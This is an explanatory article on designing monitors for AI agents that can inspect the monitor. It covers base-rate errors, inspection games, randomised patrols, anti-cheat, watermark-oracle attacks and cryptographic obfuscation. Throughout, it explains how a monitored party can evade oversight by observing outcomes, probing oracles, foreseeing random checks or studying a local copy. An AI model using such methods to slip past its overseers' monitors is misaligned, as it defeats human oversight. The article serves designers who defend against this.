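# Monitoring AI systems when the monitored party can inspect the monitor

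## What a monitor is and how much of it the monitored party can reach

A monitor is a program, a model or a person that reviews what another party does and flags or blocks some of it. Banks monitor card payments, mail providers monitor incoming messages, and game companies monitor players. AI developers monitor AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with little supervision. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of records of the company's internal coding agents in five months.

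The monitored party is whoever the monitor watches. Most monitored parties have nothing to hide, but a few would like to break a rule without being caught, and they have a reason to study the monitor. How well it works against them depends on its accuracy and on how much of it they can see, test or copy. Makers of copy protection and anti-cheat software for games have faced this problem for decades, and AI developers have faced it more recently.

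### Scores, thresholds and errors

An automated monitor usually consists of a scoring function and a threshold, t. The function takes a record of behaviour, x, and returns a number, s(x), which is higher the more suspicious the record looks. The record might be a network log, a list of the programs running on a PC, or the transcript of an AI agent's work. The monitor flags the record if s(x) is at least t and otherwise lets it pass.

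There are several ways to build the score. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two that were already standard in software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Signature detection compares the record with a list of known attacks, so it has trouble with attacks not yet on the list. Anomaly detection scores a record by how unusual it is for that user or machine. It can catch new attacks, but an attacker may be able to train it to treat misbehaviour as normal. A newer method uses a language model to read and rate the record.

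Any of these can go wrong in two ways. The miss rate is the share of real violations that the monitor fails to flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it does flag. (The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is a different and usually much larger number.)

Suppose a monitor with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate reviews 10,000 actions, of which 10 are violations. It catches 9 of the violations, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless actions. A reviewer then has to check about 109 flagged actions, of which only 9, or roughly one in twelve, are violations.

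Lowering the threshold can catch the missed violation, but it also flags more harmless actions. If the new setting catches all 10 violations and raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, the reviewer gets about 510 flags, of which one in 51 is real. The change catches one more violation and adds about 400 false alarms.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Write b for the share of actions that are violations, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then the probability that a flagged action is really a violation is

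b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f).

When violations are rare, b is tiny and 1 − b is nearly 1, so the result depends mostly on f. Axelsson calculated this for a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If its detection rate drops to 70%, the share of real alarms falls only to about 58%. If it still misses nothing but its false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives an example with far more frequent attacks. If 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector is right 90% of the time, about 92% of its alarms are still false.

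This matters because someone has to act on the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on how people who guard computer networks respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that if half of all alarms are false, most operators stop believing them. A very low alarm threshold can therefore protect less than a higher one, because the reviewer stops checking the alarms.

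Both error rates assume that the monitor will face cases like the ones it was tested on. A developer measures the miss rate on a fixed collection of known violations, so a miss rate of 10% means that one in ten of those got through. A monitored party that knows nothing about the monitor might well do no better than that. One that can work out which violations get through will commit only violations of that kind, and the miss rate against it will be close to 100%, even though the monitor has not changed.

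### Observe, probe, run

How close a monitored party can come to that position depends on its access to the monitor. Three levels of access are worth distinguishing, and the example of a student whose university runs essays through a plagiarism checker illustrates all three.

At the lowest level she can only *observe*. She knows that the program compares essays with published texts, and she has seen some classmates' reports. This tells her something about what the checker reacts to, but she is limited to the cases that other people happened to produce.

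If the university lets students submit drafts before the deadline, she can *probe* by changing one paragraph, resubmitting and seeing whether the score moves. This tells her far more than a collection of other people's reports, because she chooses the cases. Every trial still passes through the university's server, though, so the university can count her trials, cap them, or become suspicious if she submits forty drafts.

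With the checker installed on her own laptop, she can now run it as often as she likes without anyone else seeing the trials. She can also read the program to learn how it arrives at a score. When she hands the essay in, she will already know the result of the official check.

Computer scientists have overlapping terms for these. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) uses "black-box access" to mean that people can reason about a system only from its inputs and outputs, which corresponds to probing. "White-box access" means that people can examine the whole mechanism, as someone can with a copy and the skill to take it apart.

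Online games offer real examples of all three. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, studied the software that game companies use to find cheating programs on players' computers. They surveyed 80 websites that sell cheats and found that most have a status page showing whether each cheat currently works or is detected by the anti-cheat. A player who reads that page is observing. The researchers probed by writing 14 small experiments, most aimed at a single defence, trying them on 11 popular shooting games, and noting whether the game blocked the attempt, crashed or banned the account. Every player of a protected game is at the level of running the anti-cheat, since it is installed on their own PC with the game.

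A monitored party can have more access to one part of a monitor than to another. *Battlefield 1*, one of the 11 games, had almost no anti-cheat on the player's machine and relied instead on statistical analysis on the company's servers. Players have no copy of that analysis to run, so they can at most play and see what happens.

### The man at the end

A person who has a copy of a monitor can study it but may not be able to alter the one whose verdict is used. The student can practice on her laptop as long as she likes, but the verdict on her record comes from the university's machine, which she can't alter. A game player can try to alter the monitor as well as study it, because the anti-cheat program on the player's PC is the one that guards the game.

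Researchers in software protection call this adversary a man-at-the-end attacker. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (Schrittwieser, 2023) gives the usual definition: an attacker who has full control over the system on which the software runs and wants to extract something from that software or change what it does. The name is a variation on the "man in the middle", an eavesdropper on the network between two honest parties, such as a customer and her bank. *Software Protection* (Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues, 2011) points out that most computer security assumes that the threat comes from outside and that whoever operates the computer is on the defender's side. Without that assumption, the adversary can "examine, probe, and modify" the software at will.

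Falcarin and colleagues use an electricity meter as an example, and Collberg returns to it in *Engineering Code Obfuscation*. A smart meter measures how much electricity a household uses and reports it to the utility company, but it hangs on the wall of the household, the one party that gains if it reports too little.

An attacker who targets a company over the internet begins with very little access, perhaps only what a web page allows any visitor. By contrast, *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) describes man-at-the-end attackers as working in their own laboratories, with tools that pause a program, take it apart or simulate the machine around it. These attackers also control the machine's other services, so the defender can rely only on protection inside the program itself and on any server the attacker cannot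 reach. Basile and colleagues say such protection is meant to delay attacks and make them cost more than they bring in, not to stop them altogether. Falcarin and colleagues likewise expect no program to survive for long in hostile hands, however well its makers protect it, and conclude that the protection has to be renewable, meaning that the maker can replace it after release.

Control over the machine comes in degrees. Collins and colleagues argue that the typical buyer of a game cheat is weaker than the textbook attacker, because a product for ordinary customers has to work on an unaltered copy of Windows. On such a system, the anti-cheat can carry Microsoft's signature and run in the kernel, the most privileged layer of the operating system, while the cheat is unsigned. The researchers still found cheats on sale for every game they studied, although in theory this advantage should be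 enough to stop cheating.

Antivirus software is technically similar to anti-cheat software. Both scan for the signatures of known programs, watch for suspicious behaviour, and run on a machine that the defender does not own. *Anti-Cheat Technology in Online Gaming*, a set of Rutgers University course notes, identifies the user as the main difference, because nobody installs a virus on purpose, while a cheater installs the cheat willingly and is prepared to get around any protection. The owner of a PC will normally keep antivirus software up to date and heed its warnings, but with anti-cheat software, the person who holds the administrator's password may be the opponent. A technique's good record against viruses is therefore weak evidence that it will work against the owner of the machine.

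### Kerckhoffs's principle, and why monitors fit it badly

The security of a cipher must depend only on the choice of key, and its designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives this as the modern form of a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. His *La cryptographie militaire* listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. Another was that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked.

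Kerckhoffs used the word secrecy to refer to the material part of the system, meaning its tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices, rather than the key. He was criticising the code dictionary that the French army then used. He objected that if too many people hold a copy of something that must stay secret, any engagement in which one of them takes part may expose it, even if none of them is a traitor. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

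Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, gave the idea its mathematical form in 1949. For Shannon a secrecy system is never a single way of scrambling a message. It is a whole family of transformations, one for each key. The sender picks key number i and turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", which means that the enemy knows the entire family and how likely each key is, and lacks only the value of i. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. (A large number of keys does not make a cipher strong by itself. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough, in principle, to single out the right one.)

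He called his assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because the users of any system must expect the enemy to discover it eventually. He answered the objection that a real enemy often does not know the system by treating the unknown design as part of the key. The enemy then has a list of plausible designs, some more likely than others, and must work out which one is in use.

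Shannon notes that a system with only one key "has no secrecy", because the legitimate reader and the codebreaker then possess the same information. Many monitors are like this, with one scoring function and one threshold, and anyone who holds both can compute every verdict that the operator can. If the operator relies on keeping them hidden, the whole decision rule serves as a key, and a poor one. A cipher's key is short, and its users can swap it for an equally good, unrelated one, but a new monitor takes work to build, and its makers have to measure its error rates again. The new monitor also has to flag the same violations as the old one, so the two will probably be similar, and some of what a monitored party learned about the old rule will still apply. Kerckhoffs's code dictionary had much the same defect, since it was also a large secret that was slow to replace.

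Petitcolas takes from Kerckhoffs the general lesson that every secret is a point where a security system may break, so a designer should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily. Gantmann and Akhawe note in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who quote the principle often forget the part about replacement. Replacement is the harder part for monitors. Kerckhoffs thought a changeable key was essential but warned against relying on it too much. He called it a deceptive advantage because nobody could count on changing keys on schedule through a long campaign.

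A monitor can work without being secret. If its score exactly matched the rule it enforces, its owner could publish all of it, and the only way to pass would be to follow the rule. A speed camera comes close to this, because a driver who knows exactly how it measures speed still has to slow down in front of it. Secrecy matters where the score and the rule differ, because it conceals the monitor's mistakes. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a design adds some protection, since an attacker first has to work out the design. They object to systems that have little other protection, and how far that objection applies to monitors of AI systems is disputed.

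Random selection can also give a monitor something that works like a key. Suppose that human reviewers inspect 5% of all actions, chosen at random after the actions occur. The monitored party may know everything about this arrangement except the result of each new draw. If the reviewers recognise every violation they see, a party that commits 20 violations has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of escaping detection, but a party that needs to commit only one has a 95% chance.

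## What watching and testing a monitor reveals, and how designers limit it

A reviewer who inspects 5% of actions at random will miss a single violation 19 times out of 20. That may still be enough to deter a violator, depending on what the violator stands to gain and lose. Game theorists have studied this trade-off in models called inspection games since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on how to inspect for treaty violations. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, surveys the field and lists later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

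### The inspection game

An inspector decides whether to check, and a monitored party decides whether to break a rule. If the party breaks it and gets away with it, it gains g. If the inspector catches it, it loses f. The inspector checks a case with probability p, and a check exposes a violation with probability d, so the chance of catching any one violation is pd. On average, a violation is worth

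(1 − pd)g − pd·f.

Obeying the rule is worth zero. Violation therefore stops paying once

pd ≥ g/(g + f).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold, in different notation, for a state tempted to violate an arms control treaty it has signed.

If g = 1 and f = 9, the threshold is 1/10. If a check exposes a violation half the time (d = 0.5), the inspector has to check 20% of cases to reach that threshold. Nine violations in ten would then succeed, but the party would still have nothing to gain from trying, because it would lose as much from the one failure as it would gain from the nine successes.

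The threshold depends heavily on the penalty, f. If f falls from 9 to 1, the threshold rises to one half, and the same inspector has to check every case. With no penalty, the threshold is 1, so the inspector would have to catch every violation. A poor detector also limits what the inspector can achieve. If a check exposes only 5% of violations, even checking every case will not reach the 10% that the example requires.

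False alarms make deterrence harder because a party that obeys the rules can also be penalized. Avenhaus includes them in a second version of the model. In the example above, suppose that a check wrongly flags one innocent case in ten and that the party then receives the full penalty of 9. An innocent party now loses 0.9 per check on average, and the inspector has to check about 24% of cases instead of 20%.

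All of this assumes that the monitored party weighs gains against losses and that the inspector knows roughly what both are. Someone set on one particular violation, whatever the consequences, will not be deterred by a 10% risk, and it is far from obvious what would count as a loss for an AI agent.

### Knowing the odds and knowing the draw

The calculation doesn't require p to be secret. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, studied an inspector who can announce the probabilities in advance. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends that analysis and imagines the inspector deciding whether to inspect in each period by spinning a roulette wheel whose odds anyone can verify.

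Announcing the odds of inspection helps the inspector. When both sides choose at the same moment, both randomise, and the inspectee sometimes breaks the rules. When the inspector commits to the same odds first, the inspectee obeys for as long as any inspections remain. The public wheel makes this commitment credible. Without it, the inspectee might suspect that an inspector who expects obedience will skip inspections to save resources, and would then stop obeying.

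If the party learns the result of the spin before it acts, it knows which 20% of cases the inspector will check. It then breaks the rule only in the other 80% and gains 1 each time. Raising the penalty from 9 to 9,000 makes no difference, because the party never incurs it.

A partial leak also weakens monitoring, though less than a full one. If the party can foresee half of the checks, it avoids those cases, and the inspector checks only 11% of the rest. With d = 0.5, the party's chance of getting caught is under 6%, short of the 10% needed. The inspector would have to check a third of all cases to bring that chance back to 10%.

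Something like this seems to have happened on Munich's public transport. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the ticket inspectors cost. Avenhaus models the case as an inspection game in which the right share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine, and fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks. Munich checked close to that share. One reason Avenhaus gives for the shortfall is that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before they can check tickets.

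Past inspections can also reveal information about future ones. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the inspectee can count them as they occur. The smallest case has two days, one inspection that never misses a violation, and the same gain of 1 and loss of 9. If the inspectee cannot tell whether the inspection has already happened, the inspector can choose the day by tossing a coin, and a violation on either day then has an expected value to the inspectee of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4.

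An inspectee that can see when the inspector comes can wait until the second day to act. If the inspector comes on the first day, there will be no inspection on the second. If the inspector chose the day by coin toss, waiting would give the inspectee a gain of 1 in half of all cases, at no risk. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector does best to come on the first day with a probability of only 1/11 and otherwise on the second. This limits the inspectee's average gain to 1/11 but cannot reduce it to zero.

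Avenhaus reaches a similar result for inspections at an unknown time within a year. A smaller penalty is enough to keep the inspectee honest if it cannot observe the inspections. A designer can avoid the problem of the free second day by making a fresh random draw for each case instead of spending a fixed budget, but the workload will then vary.

### Patrols by lottery

Security planners have used the announced-odds version of the game in practice, usually calling it a Stackelberg game. The defender commits to a set of probabilities. The attacker learns them, perhaps by watching for months, and then picks a target.

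The best probabilities for guarding different targets are rarely equal. For example, one dog team might guard two airport terminals, where an attack on an unguarded terminal is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B, and an attack on a guarded one is worth nothing. If the team splits its time evenly, the attacker chooses A and expects to gain 1.5. If the team spends three quarters of its time at A, the attacker expects 0.75 at either terminal, and can't do better even by knowing these probabilities exactly.

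Los Angeles International Airport began using a system of this kind, called ARMOR, in August 2007. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes how it randomises the checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of canine patrols inside the terminals. The paper explains that guards cannot cover everything all the time, and adversaries can observe and exploit patterns in what they do cover. The program also allows for uncertainty about what kind of attacker it faces, which eases the problem of guessing g and f. Staff can adjust or override the schedule, according to *ARMOR Security for Los Angeles International Airport* (2008). This makes the system practical to run, but overrides that follow a habit could bring back the patterns that randomisation was meant to remove.

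ARMOR's use at a major airport shows that an organisation can run its patrols this way. It is weak evidence that the patrols deterred anyone, because attacks on any single airport are so rare that a year without one proves little.

The defence also depends on keeping each day's draw hidden. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) reviews deployed systems that assume an attacker knows the probabilities but cannot see, even in part, which targets are protected at that moment. An attacker watching on the day may be able to see this. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) applies the distinction to computer networks. It compares attackers who know the current defence exactly, those who know only how often the defender has used each option, and those who know nothing.

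### What free attempts are worth

If the monitored party can test the monitor as well as watch it, it can learn from failed attempts. If it is not penalized for them, it can keep trying.

Consider a monitor with a miss rate of 1%, which sounds strong. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 100 attempts that comes to 63%. It passes one half at 69 attempts and reaches 95% at about 300.

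Now suppose the operator ends the party's access at the first flag. The party can succeed only if its first attempt gets through, so its chance of success drops from 63% to 1%, even though the monitor's accuracy hasn't changed.

The same arithmetic applies to innocent people. If the monitor also has a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest user who performs 100 harmless actions has a 63% chance of losing access. To bring that below 1%, the false-alarm rate has to be about 1 in 10,000. If the operator instead keeps the 1% rate but revokes access only after a third flag, the honest user's risk falls to about 8%, while the violator's chance of at least one success rises only to 3%.

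A ban also has to be hard to evade. If the violator can return under a new name, each new account gives them another 1% chance of success, so they will need 100 accounts on average to succeed once. At $30 an account, one success costs about $3,000. If accounts are free, the ban achieves very little.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. If someone submits the same file 100 times to a monitor that always gives the same answer, the chance of success stays at 1%. Small variations on a single idea may raise it only slightly. In those cases the formula overstates the danger.

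It can also understate the danger. A miss rate is an average, and a 1% miss rate may mean that the monitor catches 99 kinds of violation every time and misses one kind every time. A party that tries each kind once is then certain to get through within 100 attempts, and will need about 50 on average. If each verdict also helps the party choose its next attempt, its chance of success rises with each try.

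### A music detector opened to the public

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to break six technologies it was considering for copy protection. Four were watermarks, which are slight, inaudible changes to a recording that carry information. A music player would contain a watermark detector and refuse to play a marked song that had been compressed. The detector was thus a monitor, and anyone who could make the watermark undetectable could evade it.

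The challenge ran for about three weeks. For each watermark, entrants received three files: a song without the watermark, the same song with it, and a different song with it. They had to produce a copy of the third file that sounded the same but had no detectable watermark. SDMI did not tell them how the watermarks worked or give them the detector, but it provided an online "oracle" where they could check whether a file met the challenge.

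A team of academic researchers took part but gave up a share of the small cash prize, because accepting it would have meant signing a confidentiality agreement. Craver, McGregor and colleagues (2001) reported in *Reading Between the Lines* that they had defeated all four watermarks and that SDMI's oracles had confirmed each success. They acknowledged some debate over whether their altered files sounded good enough to trained listeners. They also noted that a real infringer would have had more to work with than the entrants and would not have faced a three-week deadline.

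Besides the oracle, the entrants had a marked and an unmarked copy of the same song, so the oracle may not account for the whole result. Freedom to Tinker's *How Watermarks Fail* (2006), a blog post by one of the team, explains that the differences between two such files show where the watermark is. It adds that an attacker without such files can usually still defeat a watermark with access to a device that detects it.

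The two remaining challenges, which concerned technologies other than watermarks, hint at how much each kind of access contributed. In one, the entrants had samples but the oracle was broken and rejected every submission as invalid. The team worked out a good deal about the design and could not prove that it was right. In the other, the oracle came with no music samples at all, and the team decided not to analyse it. With both samples and a working oracle, they had succeeded four times out of four. (The technologies differed, so this is only a rough comparison.)

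SDMI had counted on keeping its designs secret, and that secrecy was the first thing to fail. Once the team had learned enough to know what to search for, it found a published patent that appeared to match one of the schemes. The consortium then tried to keep the results secret. In April 2001 its secretary wrote to warn the researchers that publication could expose them to legal action, saying that one of the watermarks was already in commercial use. The team withdrew its talk from a workshop later that month. The Register reported that Edward Felten, who led the team, presented the findings at a USENIX conference in Washington that summer without being arrested.

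Stalder (2001), in *Lessons from the SDMI Challenge*, reposted the draft they had meant to present, along with the legal letter. The draft ends with a sweeping judgement: "we believe no public watermark-based scheme intended to thwart copying will succeed". The later conference version omits that sentence and discusses only the six technologies. The 2006 blog post takes a position between the two. It argues that watermarks can work well when the detector is kept out of public hands, as when a company searches radio broadcasts for its own marked recordings, but that they work badly in copy protection, where every customer's player must contain a detector that the customer can test or take apart.

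A later contest, Break Our Watermarking System, shows more clearly what testing alone can reveal, because entrants received three marked images and online access to a detector but no unmarked originals to compare. In *Reverse-Engineering a Watermark Detector Using an Oracle*, Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) describe how they worked out the main features of the secret design from the detector's answers and won the first phase. Their altered images averaged 39 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the original, above the required 30. The organisers published the algorithm for the second phase, and the winner reached 58 decibels, or roughly 77 times less distortion. Secrecy therefore made the attack cruder but did not prevent it, though the second phase also gave people more time to improve their methods.

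The number of queries matters more for designers. The three researchers later built an automated method that needed about 1,000 queries on average to estimate a single property of a test detector. During the contest, people guided by their knowledge of common watermark designs had needed only dozens. A query limit that would stop a search made without that knowledge may therefore not stop an expert.

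Researchers don't yet know whether a detector can be made public safely in practice. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) looked for an image watermark that survives editing, can't be forged by others, and can be checked by anyone. They proved that such a scheme exists in theory, but found no existing one that has all three properties.

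### Slower, scarcer and vaguer answers

Entrants could use SDMI's oracle to check whether they had succeeded, and could try again without penalty if they had failed. Operators of other monitors can give less feedback, limit retries, or penalize failed attempts, but each of these measures also burdens someone other than the violator.

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of trials. Someone who needs 50 queries but may make 10 a month will take five months. If the monitor misses 1% of attempts and the person learns nothing from failures, five trials give only a 5% chance of success. But a cap on each account does little against a person with many accounts, and it restricts honest heavy users, such as a student checking every draft of a long thesis.

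Operators can also reveal less in each answer. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so in principle a tester needs 20 well-chosen trials to single out one threshold among about a million. With a score from 0 to 99, the tester could distinguish as many possibilities in three trials. Hiding the score and the reasons therefore slows a tester considerably but does not stop one. Entrants in the watermark contests succeeded with little more than yes-or-no answers.

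Game companies often delay bans instead. They let detected cheaters keep playing for days or weeks, then ban many accounts at once, which players call a ban wave. When a ban is immediate, the maker of a cheating program learns that the latest version has a problem and can warn customers the same day through a status page, which Collins and colleagues found on most cheat-selling sites. A wave bans users of several versions together, so the maker has a harder time working out which change led to their detection.

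Delaying responses works best against a tester who needs each answer before choosing the next trial. If responses come in waves every four weeks, twenty trials take 80 weeks. A tester with a thousand accounts could instead run trials in parallel and narrow a million possible thresholds to one in two waves. Delay therefore works much better when accounts are expensive.

Cheaters keep spoiling matches while they wait to be banned. If a company detects 1,000 cheaters over a four-week cycle, and each plays three matches a day and waits two weeks on average for a ban, they could spoil as many as 42,000 matches. Delay can also undo the deterrent. In Avenhaus's model of inspections over time, the violator's gain grows with each day before detection. If a player gains 1 unit a day from cheating and loses 9 when banned, any delay longer than nine days leaves the player better off cheating, even if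 they are certain to be caught.

Some violations have to be stopped immediately. A bank must block a fraudulent transfer before it goes through, even though the block shows the fraudster that the transfer was detected.

In a hardware ban, the company records identifying details of the player's computer and refuses any new account from the same machine. This raises f in the inspection game. If a new account is free, f is close to zero and the company would have to catch nearly every violation. If a banned player has to spend three times what a violation is worth to get back in, catching a quarter of violations is enough. But the identifying details come from a machine that the player controls, so a player who can falsify them escapes the ban. The ban may also affect people who have done nothing wrong, such as a sibling who shares the computer or someone who buys it second-hand.

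Withholding the reasons for a ban does the most harm to players flagged by mistake, who may be the majority of those flagged when violations are rare. They cannot point out the error if they don't know the reason, and the company loses one of its few ways of finding out how often it is wrong. But if the company explains bans on appeal, violators will appeal too and learn from the explanations. It can reduce this conflict by letting a reviewer with no stake in the case see all the evidence while the player sees only the decision, though an innocent player must then trust the reviewer. It can also release the reasons once it has replaced the rule behind them, but then the player has to wait.

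## Hiding the monitor's code by obfuscation

Query caps, delayed bans and withheld reasons work only while the monitored party has to go through the operator to reach the monitor. A party that can run its own copy, like the student with the plagiarism checker on her laptop, can bypass the operator. The operator can still try to protect the copy by obfuscation, which means rewriting the program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Makers of anti-cheat software and of copy protection such as Denuvo use obfuscation heavily.

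A simple obfuscator replaces every meaningful name in a program with a random one, so "fuel level" might become "q7x". Others add branches that appear able to run but never do, or cut the program into small pieces and disguise the order in which the pieces run. These changes make the program harder to read, but nobody can say in advance how much harder, or whether a better tool will undo them. Cryptographers have looked for a kind of obfuscation with a guarantee.

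### The virtual black box

Ideally, a copy of the code would be no more useful than a website that runs the program on request. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, turn this into a definition. An obfuscator O takes a program C and produces a new program O(C) that computes the same function and is not unreasonably larger. In addition, for every efficient method A of examining the code, there must be an efficient method S that only sends queries to C and does almost equally well:

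|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

Here A reads the obfuscated code and answers a yes-or-no question about the original. S must answer the same question given only the size of C and the replies to its queries. The term α is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the program grows. An obfuscator that meets these conditions turns every program into a "virtual black box".

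If a monitor were obfuscated this way, someone with a copy could still test cases on it, but reading the code or pausing it partway through a run would reveal nothing more.

### Two programs that no obfuscator can hide

Barak and colleagues proved, in work they first presented in 2001, that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof uses two small programs built around two random secrets, a and b, each k bits long:

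C(x) = b if x = a, and k zeros otherwise.

D(P) = 1 if the program P returns b when given a, and 0 otherwise.

The program C outputs b only when given the input a. D takes another program as input and tests whether it outputs b when given a.

Someone with obfuscated copies of C and D can feed the copy of C to the copy of D without understanding either one. D then runs C on a, receives b and returns 1. This works however thoroughly the obfuscator scrambled C, because the scrambled version must still return b on input a.

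Someone who can only query C and D will almost certainly get nothing but zeros. C returns zeros for every input except a, which is one of 2ᵏ possibilities. D accepts programs, but it returns 1 only for a program that returns b on input a, and they would have to write that program without knowing either secret. If k is 128, a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would give them about one chance in a trillion of finding a.

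Now replace C with a program Z that returns zeros for every input. The person with the copies can tell, because D now returns 0 (except in the very unlikely case that b is all zeros). The person with only queries sees zeros in both cases and can't tell C from Z. The definition forbids this, because someone with the copies can answer a yes-or-no question that someone with only queries can't.

The definition concerns one program, so Barak and colleagues join C and D into a single program with an extra input bit that selects which of them runs. Anyone who has the joint program can split it and give C to D as input. Circuits accept only inputs of a fixed length, and the obfuscated C may be too long for D, so the proof for circuits uses a more elaborate version of D.

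The proof relies on the fact that a program is a short description of everything it does, which another program can take as input. A list of the program's past answers can't serve as such a description. The result also holds if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, if it has to hide only a single bit, or if its output program may make occasional errors.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it leaves open whether some programs can be hidden. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and ask whether obfuscation might work for a restricted class of programs that still includes useful ones.

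Password checks are the standard example of programs that can be hidden. The checking program doesn't need to contain the password, only a scrambled version that it can compare with a scrambled guess. Cryptographers call a function that accepts a single input and rejects all others a point function. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) includes a theorem that point functions can be hidden, given certain cryptographic assumptions. The program C above is close to a password check, and it becomes impossible to hide only when paired with D.

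Functions at the other extreme can be learned completely through queries. Barak and colleagues note that these are trivially obfuscatable, because the code contains nothing that queries would not reveal. One example is a monitor that flags bank transfers above a secret limit. A few well-chosen trials would reveal the limit, so even perfect obfuscation would do little to protect it. A monitor that reads transcripts and weighs many signs at once is much harder to learn exactly, and the theorem doesn't settle whether such a monitor could be hidden.

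### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Since the ideal can't be achieved in general, Barak and colleagues suggested weaker definitions that their proof doesn't rule out. The most important, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient method can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

For example, one monitor counts how many of three warning signs are present and flags the record if it finds at least two. Another checks each pair of signs and flags the record if both signs in any pair are present. The two monitors always give the same verdict, so if the developer pads the shorter one to equal length and then obfuscates one of them, nobody can tell which it was. If the monitors disagreed about even one record, the definition would not guarantee this.

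This kind of obfuscation is easy with unlimited computing time. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) reviews a simple method that searches all circuits up to the size of the original for those that compute the same function, then outputs the first in a fixed order. Both monitors above would produce the same circuit, so no one could tell from the output which one had been obfuscated. But the search is far too slow for any program of realistic size, so the difficulty is in finding an efficient method.

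The guarantee covers a secret in the code if another program of the same size could give the same outputs without containing that secret. If a monitor reports only a yes or no, its internal scores may be covered, but the boundary between what it flags and what it passes is not, because its outputs reveal that boundary. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a result by Goldwasser and Rothblum that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is also a best-possible one, which means roughly that no other method hides more. For some programs, however, even the best possible obfuscation may hide little.

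For years the evidence that efficient versions exist was shaky. Researchers proposed many constructions, each of which depended on a new mathematical assumption made up for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of those assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction based only on problems that people had studied for other reasons. It needs four assumptions:

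- Learning with errors: many linear equations in secret numbers, each off by a small random amount, look like pure noise to anyone without the secret.
- Learning parity with noise: the same holds if most of the equations are exact and a few are completely wrong.
- Simple pseudorandom generators: a function can stretch a short random seed into a longer string that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.
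- SXDH: in certain pairs of algebraic groups, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ cannot tell gˣʸ from a random element.

Earlier work had come close using three of these assumptions, all but the one about parity with noise, but it still needed a generator with a partly public seed, whose output could be computed from the private part with polynomials of degree two. Jain and colleagues built this generator by masking an ordinary generator's seed with the noisy equations of the second assumption. Most of those equations are exact, so removing the mask recovers most of the seed, and a small amount of precomputed data corrects the rest.

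The theorem makes it much more credible that this kind of obfuscation is possible, but doesn't make it practical. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reports that in one early line of constructions, the size of the obfuscated program grew with the 10.92th power of the original's size, s, and later with s⁵. Even at s⁵, ignoring constant factors, a formula of size 1,000 becomes a program of size 10¹⁵.

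In 2025, Ma, Dai and Shi reduced the overhead of obfuscation to nearly proportional to the size of the program plus the size of a proof that two versions of it are equivalent, for programs that have a short proof of this kind. Diamond iO, also from 2025, replaced a computationally heavy step of repeated encryption with simpler matrix operations. These results describe how the overhead grows, and the fixed overhead per operation can still be enormous. Schrittwieser's 2023 survey of software protection judged cryptographic obfuscation "far from ready for widespread, general use in practice" and left it out of its main analysis.

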